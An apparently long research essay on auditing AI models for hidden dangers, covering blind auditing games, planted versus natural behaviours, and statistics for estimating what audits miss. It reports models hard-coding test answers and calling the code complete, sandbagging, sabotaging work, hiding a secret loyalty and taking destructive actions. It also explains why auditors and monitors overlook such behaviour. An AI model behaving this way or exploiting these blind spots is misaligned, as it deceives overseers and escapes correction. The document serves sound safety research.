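One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems. The model wrote code that returned the answers to the known test cases and presented it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder produced features with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This label is close to the right subject, since code that cheats in this way has to match the expected inputs and outputs. But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't give the model an impossible problem to see what it wrote.

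The label correctly described the feature's subject but not the model's conduct, and a model that is good at programming contests would presumably have similar features. To infer the behaviour from the label, an agent had to imagine a specific way a model might misbehave with test cases. Researchers have a name for this kind of cheating, so that inference would be harder for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described.

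Another model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agents saw Petri's summaries, which described this directly, but they mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and missed the planted behaviour.

The agent's mistaking steadily growing enthusiasm for sycophancy is the closest thing in these games to a direct observation of an auditor replacing an unfamiliar pattern with the nearest familiar one. Few lists of dangers include growing enthusiasm, but nearly all include sycophancy. The two look alike in any single answer and differ only in how they develop over a conversation. An agent that settled on sycophancy had no reason to compare the first answer with the tenth. The mistake would also be hard to spot in a report, because sycophancy is a sensible finding about a model that gushes at its users.

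In both cases, the behaviour can be described in a sentence of ordinary words, and the judge recognised correct guesses. The agents had trouble coming up with those guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easier than generating the right one.

Agents also underused useful tools. They never used the unassisted version of text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a shorter account of the work that agents often tried a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

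The benchmark also contained an unfamiliar behaviour by accident. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for odd behaviour that they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the audited model didn't stop at the end of its answer and went on to write the user's reply as well. Almost all of these transcripts came from models given one of the two kinds of training against confessing. The researchers traced the problem to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

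No agent could have won by reporting this fault, because the judge compared guesses only with the planted behaviour. The scan found it because someone had asked for anything unplanned. This result is encouraging for open searches, at least when the symptom is visible in the text and as common as this one.

### How preset scenarios changed the findings

Petri's sabotage scenarios lowered the agent's overall success rate by less than five percentage points, but the changes in which behaviours it found were much larger.

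With Petri's summaries, the agent detected the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with chat alone. Another group of models deferred to users even when they were wrong, and the agent identified this in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, up from 17. If these had been the only two behaviours in the benchmark, total successes would have gone from 77 to 78, and Petri would have appeared to make almost no difference.

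The agents' behaviour during the audits helps explain the change. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that had only chat. Half of those that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. So besides drawing attention towards sabotage, the summaries may have made further investigation seem less necessary.

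This experiment is stronger evidence that a list can misdirect an audit than the DECODE study, in which a single expert was anchored, because it kept the models and the agent the same. But Petri supplied real transcripts as well as a set of concerns, and the agents received only the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The experiment can't separate the effect of the preset scenarios from that of reading 50 alarming summaries.

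### When auditors know the category

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the auditors, called the blue team, knew what kind of danger to look for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked them to find models that were sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability on a test. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of misses, auditors with this knowledge should do well.

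The final game had five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could study transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. They correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

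The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms. Taylor and colleagues report that the team found the probes hard to calibrate and trust. Naming the danger in advance and training a detector for a related concept were therefore not enough. The result comes from one blue team and a determined red team, and Taylor and colleagues say it can't support any estimate of a detection rate.

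Auditors who knew the category did much better in a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that didn't. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. This audit probably went better than the sandbagging game mainly because the saboteurs made no particular effort to hide.

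On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But that information was lost when the agent combined the transcripts into a report and a set of average scores. All five models misbehaved in various ways, and the clear cases of sabotage didn't stand out. The researcher found these cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

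One of the most useful scores was for unprompted bizarre behaviour. It doesn't correspond to a particular danger, but many of the transcripts that exposed the saboteurs ranked high on it. Auditors might therefore benefit from a category for things that are merely strange. However, this score applied to what the models did, and it is less obvious how to score a feature for strangeness.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) comes closest to testing how an auditor's knowledge affects detection. Lamerton and Roger audited the same models at five levels of auditor knowledge. The models had a secret loyalty to one politician that appeared only under certain conditions. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. To the second level's information,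 the third added the conditions, the fourth added the politician's name, and the fifth added both.

With fixed sets of questions and prompts, the detection rate was 0% at each of the first three levels, so knowing the category or when the loyalty would appear made no measurable difference. The fourth level provided a specific name, which is much more than auditors can expect to have. Direct questions then revealed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts on the four main models, and most other techniques did worse.

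When a technique never succeeds, its results can't show whether one hint is better than another, because both score zero. The questions at the higher levels also mentioned the politician or the conditions, so Lamerton and Roger changed what the model read as well as what the auditor knew. At the fifth level, even models without the loyalty sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. The auditors saw only the models' outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hint would help an auditor reading features.

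### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A miss rate from a game applies to real audits only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones. There are reasons to think planted ones are easier to find.

*Would this change your answer?* tested activation oracles, the natural language autoencoder and sparse autoencoders on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model misdescribed the output in only one of 30. A language model had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of the tools.

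None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all of them had helped in games with planted behaviours. The paper suggests that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. If a tool's output mentions submarines when the user has asked about soup, an auditor can notice this without knowing what to look for. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the names in the code, so nothing looks out of place. The tools' output generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the connection in 0.6% of cases.

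This weakens the evidence from games, because strangeness would help an auditor who has no list of dangers to look for, and a natural danger could be unfamiliar but still blend in. It doesn't show that the tools would fail in an audit, since predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden danger.

The paper also re-examined four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour, including the unexpected Russian replies. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may have saved the investigators time, but these cases don't show that it found anything an auditor wouldn't have thought of.

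How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily auditors can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour displayed it about equally often. Activation oracles and three other techniques still revealed the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

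*How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models that answered medical questions. It found that measures of a planted behaviour's realism correlated with how auditable the model was, though the paper says the correlation may not be causal.

### An experiment that would isolate familiarity

None of these games varied familiarity while keeping everything else the same. The teams in the sandbagging game knew the category but faced a determined opponent, while the agents in AuditBench didn't know the category, but some of the behaviours were visible in almost every answer. Comparing behaviours within AuditBench doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity either, because the behaviours also differed in visibility, which evidently mattered more. With chat alone, agents found the animal-welfare behaviour far more often than deference to users, although deference is close to sycophancy and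 therefore much more likely to be on an auditor's list.

Blind auditing games can show how well auditors find dangers they haven't listed, but not how well they find concepts that have no word, because the method requires a plain English description of every planted behaviour. In AuditBench, the description goes into the prompts that generate the training data, and the judge needs it to mark the auditors' guesses. Researchers can't use this procedure to plant a behaviour they can't describe, or to score an auditor who finds one.

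For unlisted dangers, a suitable experiment would change the auditor's list and leave the model alone. Researchers could plant 11 different behaviours, one per model, and write 11 lists, each naming ten of the behaviours and omitting one. Auditors would investigate each model under three conditions:

- with a list that includes the planted behaviour
- with a list of the same length that omits it
- with no list

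Every behaviour would then be listed in some audits and omitted in others, so differences in how easy the behaviours are to find would cancel out. For each behaviour b, let Lᵦ be the success rate when the list includes it and Oᵦ the rate when the list omits it. The average effect of listing a danger, over B behaviours, is

Δ = (1/B) Σ (Lᵦ − Oᵦ)

Comparing the lists that omit the behaviour with no list at all would show whether an incomplete list is worse than none.

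The number of behaviours would matter more than the number of runs. Suppose that the benefit of listing a danger varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 11 behaviours, the estimate of Δ would be uncertain by about 17 points in either direction, even with unlimited runs of each audit. With 55 behaviours, the uncertainty would fall to about 7 points. AuditBench's 896 runs per tool cover only 14 behaviours.

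The models should be neither too easy nor too hard to audit, since a hint can't help when success is already certain or impossible. Some models should have no planted behaviour, so that researchers can count false alarms. Apart from the hint, all auditors should get the same instructions. *Distill to Detect* (2026) is a useful precedent. Its auditors knew they were looking for a biased preference but not which one, and this hint stayed the same while the researchers compared different versions of a model.

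Language-model auditors pose another difficulty because they may have read about the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an auditor that didn't know of the hidden-objective game, and Prasanna and colleagues used one whose training data predated AuditBench. Even with such auditors, leaving a danger off a list doesn't remove it from the auditor's knowledge, so the experiment would measure only how much a reminder helps.

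To isolate the effect of interpretability, researchers should give some auditors only features and others only chat, and record where each audit went wrong. AuditBench already has a judge who knows the answer decide whether a tool's output contains strong evidence of the behaviour. If an auditor examined such evidence but reported something else, the auditor either misread the feature or didn't recognise the danger. A better list wouldn't have helped if the tool never produced the evidence.

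Testing whether auditors miss concepts that have no word would require a different kind of planted behaviour. Researchers could take an arbitrary direction in another model's activations and train the target model to use British spelling whenever a text scores high on that direction. They could calculate exactly when the spelling should change, but they would have no phrase for the texts that trigger it. For comparison, they would train a second model the same way to change its spelling on an equally common subject that has a name, such as gardening.

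An auditor's description of the nameless trigger would be hard to mark, so the auditor would instead predict which of 20 new texts will trigger the change, when ten of them do. *Would this change your answer?* uses a related form of scoring, in which predictors answer questions about specific edits and researchers can check each answer by running the model. If auditors could predict the change for gardening but did no better than chance for the nameless trigger, even when a dictionary had a clean feature for each, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the missing word lowers their accuracy.

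An arbitrary direction may be a poor substitute for the concepts that models form on their own, which presumably have some use and may be easier to learn from examples. Researchers could instead use a feature that several people have studied and failed to name. They would have to show that the feature was more than noise and keep the auditors from seeing the earlier attempts to name it.

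## Estimating what was missed and reporting a clean result

When an audit finds nothing dangerous, the auditors need to estimate how much they could have missed. They can test themselves on planted behaviours, compare the findings of independent teams, or use Bayes' rule to work out how much a clean result should lower their concern. All three methods rely on assumptions that tend to fail for unfamiliar concepts.

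### A perfect score on planted behaviours

Suppose auditors investigate 14 models, each with a different planted behaviour, and find all 14. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of 14 successes in a row is (1 − m)¹⁴. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

The auditors could therefore get a perfect score and still miss almost one danger in five. They would need 59 successes in a row to lower the upper bound on their miss rate to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. By the same standard, the agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which found seven of ten planted behaviours, could have a miss rate as high as 61%.

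The formula treats the 14 tests as independent. But if the behaviours fall into five groups, and auditors who find one behaviour in a group always find the others, the 14 tests count as only five and the bound is 45%. Using the same method to train every model could have a similar effect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built this way can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

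A more serious problem is that real dangers may not resemble the planted ones. Suppose a fraction u of real dangers are unlike anything the auditors have practised on. The tests put no limit on how many of those they miss, so the most that can be concluded is

overall miss rate ≤ (1 − u) × 0.19 + u

If u is 20%, the bound rises to about 35%. More tests of the same kind shrink only the first term, so even 299 successes would leave the bound above 20%. Nobody knows u, and planted tests can't measure it.

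Planted tests should also cover the rule that decides what goes into the final report. *CleanScore* (2026) describes audits of whether a model does better on the public form of benchmark questions. In simulated audits of 200 items from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the main statistical interval detected a planted ten-point advantage 96% of the time. The full rule for claiming an advantage almost never raised a false alarm, but it detected the planted advantage only 5% of the time. An interpretability team could similarly overestimate how often its audit would report a danger if it measured how often its tools surfaced a planted danger but reported only those that met a stricter standard of proof.

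A known detection rate can also correct a count of failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the failures an audit finds by the share it detects, so 20 failures at a detection rate of 20% imply about 100 in all. If the rate is unknown, the raw result gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the system is. The correction doesn't help with a clean audit, because zero divided by any detection rate is zero. If an audit catches each danger independently with probability 0.22, even a model with 12 dangers has a 5% chance of a clean result.

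### Two teams and the dangers neither can see

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many of a second catch have marks. Auditors can use this method with two teams that work separately on one model.

Suppose team A finds 12 dangerous properties, team B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Team A found 6 of team B's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of whatever is there. Its 12 findings would then be 60% of the total:

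N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different properties between them, so about 4 remain. For small counts, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version of the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives it as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of properties on both. Here it gives 19.4 properties in total, with a 95% interval from the 16 already found to about 25.

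Now suppose the model has 15 more dangerous properties that neither team could recognise. The true total is 35, but the two lists and their overlap don't change, so the estimate is still 20. The interval doesn't widen either, and 35 lies well outside it.

Unfamiliar dangers also distort the estimate when they are hard, but not impossible, to find. Suppose a model has 20 familiar dangers, which each team finds with probability 0.6, and 20 unfamiliar ones, which each team finds with probability 0.1. On average, each team lists 14 dangers and 7.4 appear on both lists, so the estimated total is about 26 instead of 40. Almost all the shared entries are familiar dangers, so the overlap makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

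If two teams divide a dictionary between them, they will rarely find the same thing, and the small overlap will make the estimate too high. Errors in matching the two lists also distort the estimate. Suppose both teams report sycophancy, but one of them actually saw growing enthusiasm and used the nearest familiar word. Counting this as a match raises the overlap from 5 to 6 and lowers the estimate from 24 to 20.

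Software engineers have more experience with the method. They adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same software, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared the estimates with data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates, because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. Auditors of AI models would struggle to make a similar correction, because they have no record of past audits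 in which somebody later counted all the unfamiliar dangers.

A recent application to AI shows that the method can work well but can also fail without being noticed. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used it to estimate how many actions an AI agent took when the logs are incomplete. In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded sessions while repeatedly cutting off the programs that relay two of the logs. The method compared the actions recorded in at least one of those logs with the actions visible in the final state of the agent's environment. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Another 23 planned runs failed integrity checks, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 90%.

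When Theodoro compared only the two relayed logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so their overlap was a poor guide to how many actions both had missed.

In a separate simulation with three logs, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common for actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so nobody could tell from the output that the interval was unreliable. Theodoro lists six conditions for trusting the count, and somebody has to check each one by reviewing how the logs work.

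Before trusting the overlap between two teams' findings, auditors need to ask how both teams could miss the same concepts. This could happen if they use the same dictionary and have read the same papers about AI risk. A list of problems that users discovered after an earlier release might be a better comparison than a second team's findings, though it would leave out dangers that nobody has noticed in use.

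### Why more auditors may not help

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a model of shared failures from reliability engineering. Let γ be the probability that a common cause makes every auditor miss a fault, and q the probability that an auditor misses it for separate reasons when there is no common cause. With k auditors, the probability that the fault escapes is

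γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

If all auditors miss the same 30% of faults (γ = 0.3) and each independently misses 40% of the rest (q = 0.4), one auditor misses 58% of all faults, two together miss 41%, and five miss 31%. Adding more auditors cannot reduce the share below 30%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander focus mainly on auditing agents that share a language model, tools or safeguards with the system they audit. Replacing the shared parts lowers γ, but probably not to zero. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. Programs with no shared code can still fail on the same difficult inputs. Unfamiliar concepts could be similarly difficult for almost all auditors, including human ones.

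Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On one set of 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. The models tended to choose the same wrong category, and in about half of these shared errors they labelled a pair a contradiction when most annotators had not.

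Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise this above 2.6. Differences in difficulty between sentence pairs, some of which are ambiguous, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. The task was very different from an audit, so these numbers don't apply to audits directly, but they make it hard to assume that auditing agents from several companies would have independent blind spots.

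### How far a clean audit should lower concern

Bayes' rule combines the result of an audit with what people believed beforehand. Let π be the prior probability that a model is dangerous, d the probability that the audit flags a dangerous model, and f the probability that it flags a safe one. After a clean result, the probability of danger is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

This example assumes a 10% prior probability that a model is dangerous and a 10% false-alarm rate. If the audit detects 58% of dangerous models, as agents with the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 0.042/0.852, or 4.9%. If it detects 22%, the average for the benchmark's hardest group of models, the probability falls only to 8.8%. If the audit flagged dangerous and safe models equally often, the probability would stay at 10%.

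The false-alarm rate has to be assumed here because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents flag safe models. A rate of 10% may be optimistic. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones, a false-alarm rate of 35%. At those rates, a clean result would lower a 10% prior to 7.2%. With the same detection rate and 10% false alarms, it would lower the prior to 5.3%. The auditors were told to start from a 50% chance of sabotage, which may have made them quicker to raise an alarm than usual.

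A single detection rate also does not show which dangers remain. Suppose the 10% prior consists of a 6% chance of a familiar danger, which the audit detects 90% of the time, and a 4% chance of an unfamiliar one, which it cannot recognise. The audit then flags models with unfamiliar dangers only as often as safe ones, 10% of the time. The average detection rate is again 58%.

| | Before the audit | After one clean audit | After two clean audits |
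|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar danger | 6% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Unfamiliar danger | 4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Either | 10% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The first clean result halves the total chance of a danger but slightly raises the chance of an unfamiliar one, because ruling out familiar dangers makes every remaining possibility a little more likely. A second clean audit of the same kind barely changes the total. Assuming that the audits are independent and that each detects every danger at a rate of 58% would give a total of 2.4% after the second audit instead of 4.3%.

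### What an honest report would contain

A reader can make calculations like these only if the report describes what the auditors did, not just that they found no evidence of dangerous features. This table shows the kind of detail that would help, with invented figures for an audit that uses a dictionary of 16,384 features.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of activation explained | 80% of the variance on records of the model's own work; 45% on the worst-rebuilt tenth of tokens |
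| Features examined | People read 500: 400 chosen by label or by activity on suspicious text, and 100 at random |
| Features left unexplained | 30 of the 100 random features, of which 4 changed the model's output consistently |
| Planted tests | Listed dangers: found 14 of 14. Ordinary dangers left off the list: 6 of 10. Triggers with no name: 1 of 8 |
| Who chose the hypotheses | The developer's safety team chose 30; outsiders who hadn't seen that list chose 12 |

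Rare concepts barely affect the average share of activation explained, so the share explained for the worst-reconstructed tokens is more useful. It shows how much activation the dictionary leaves unexplained there, which could include a concept it has missed.

The report should separate features that auditors chose from those they drew at random, because only the random sample supports a conclusion about the rest of the dictionary. If none of 100 random features looks dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the share that would look dangerous is about 3% of the dictionary, or roughly 480 features. This bound covers only dangers that the auditors would have recognised. Unexplained features that affect the model's output are the most worth studying further, and listing them would let other people try to explain them.

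The audit report should give separate scores on the planted tests for each degree of familiarity. The auditors in the example missed almost every trigger with no name, yet their overall score of 21 out of 32 planted behaviours (66%) looks respectable. The report should also describe how the red team trained the models and give the number of false alarms on models with no planted behaviour.

A record can be authentic and still cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded digital fingerprints of files at 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its instrument might have read only part of the file, usually because it had reached its size limit. A fingerprint of a partial file can be correct without verifying the rest of the file. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record in an audit should include whether the observation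 finished, what population it came from, and what the auditors excluded and why. In an interpretability audit, the exclusions would include features that a filter discarded as noise.

Some published audits already state their limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) state that they focus on whether models sabotage safety research, and also examine whether the models can distinguish a test from real use. Outsiders have also begun to check such reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google.

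### How much weight a clean audit can bear

Developers rarely rely on a clean audit alone to prove safety. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They found this reassuring but not sufficient, so they also analysed specific routes to disaster. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, counts nine. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, endorsed the overall assessment of risk but questioned some of the evidence.

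This approach gives some protection against unfamiliar concepts. A model with a goal that nobody can name would still have to act to cause a disaster, for example by inserting flaws into code or disabling a monitor. Developers can guard against those actions without understanding the goal, so the audit only has to make some of the routes to disaster less likely. The protection is weaker if nobody has thought of the harmful action either.

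Internal evidence can also add to what behaviour shows. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behaviour alone might have suggested carelessness, which would call for a different remedy.

Even a weak audit is useful if it catches what other methods miss. Suppose that, of all dangers, behavioural tests miss 50% and an interpretability audit catches only 22%. If the tests miss everything the audit catches, the two methods together miss 28%. They miss 39% if their errors are independent, and 50% if the audit catches only dangers the tests also catch. An interpretability audit that starts from transcripts flagged by behavioural tests is likely to be closer to the last case.

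Neel Nanda makes both the case for such a combination and the best-known case against relying on interpretability. He once accepted the argument that looking inside a model is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He cites an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a recent example of the view that interpretability can provide this reliability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) replies that people who hold this view recognise the deep flaws in behavioural tests but assume that interpretability has no equally serious ones. Interpretability tools make errors, and models pack many concepts into the same activations, so a confident conclusion would be hard to reach even if models never tried to hide anything.

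Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He tentatively defines "highly reliable" as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants to use interpretability alongside other methods because its errors should be less correlated with those of behavioural tests. He is less sure about the distant future, since large numbers of AI researchers might find something better.

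His argument about proving a negative bears most directly on clean audits. Showing that a model has no deception, unlike finding evidence of it, requires knowing how much of the model the auditors have understood and whether 99% would be enough. One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another reply pointed out that existing explanations account for roughly 20% to 50% of the very small parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A further objection was that a reconstruction that seems fully understood can carry hidden information in its exact numerical values.

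A different reply to Nanda is that auditors don't need a complete inventory, because a partly aligned model will tend either to deceive its developers or to help them align its successors. An audit would then only have to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which is much easier. But this argument depends on deception being the right thing to measure. Another commenter noted that an AI might harm people because it believed this was for their own good, or as a side effect of its task, so a search for malice would find nothing.

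In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes himself as a convert to probes, which he considers simple but effective. Probes don't remove this difficulty, because auditors must still choose a target in advance. In a comment under his 2025 essay, he wrote that he "would be shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models.

Supporters of interpretability have acknowledged similar problems. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* discusses Roger Grosse's outlines of how a developer might argue that a very capable model is safe. Grosse concedes that none of them fully succeeds. In the outline based on interpretability, the developer would watch for features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and go back to a weaker model if they activated more than a handful of times. In *Nicholas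 Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asks how the developer would find those features. They must almost never activate in ordinary use, but automatic labelling needs examples of a feature activating. A monitor could therefore raise no alarm because nobody had identified the relevant feature.

The dispute also affects current decisions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 supports its alignment assessment with a separate claim that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. If that claim is true, deliberate evasion is less likely, but auditors can still overlook an unfamiliar concept even in a model that isn't hiding anything. In its review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the assessment was. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the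 assessment missed.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much people want a clean audit to prove. Lowering the probability of danger from 10% to 4.9% is useful when a developer is choosing between two models or deciding what to investigate next. Lowering it to 0.1%, with the same false-alarm rate, would require an audit that detects 99.2% of dangers. To demonstrate that detection rate with 95% confidence, auditors would need to detect almost 370 planted behaviours in a row, and those behaviours would have to resemble the real danger.
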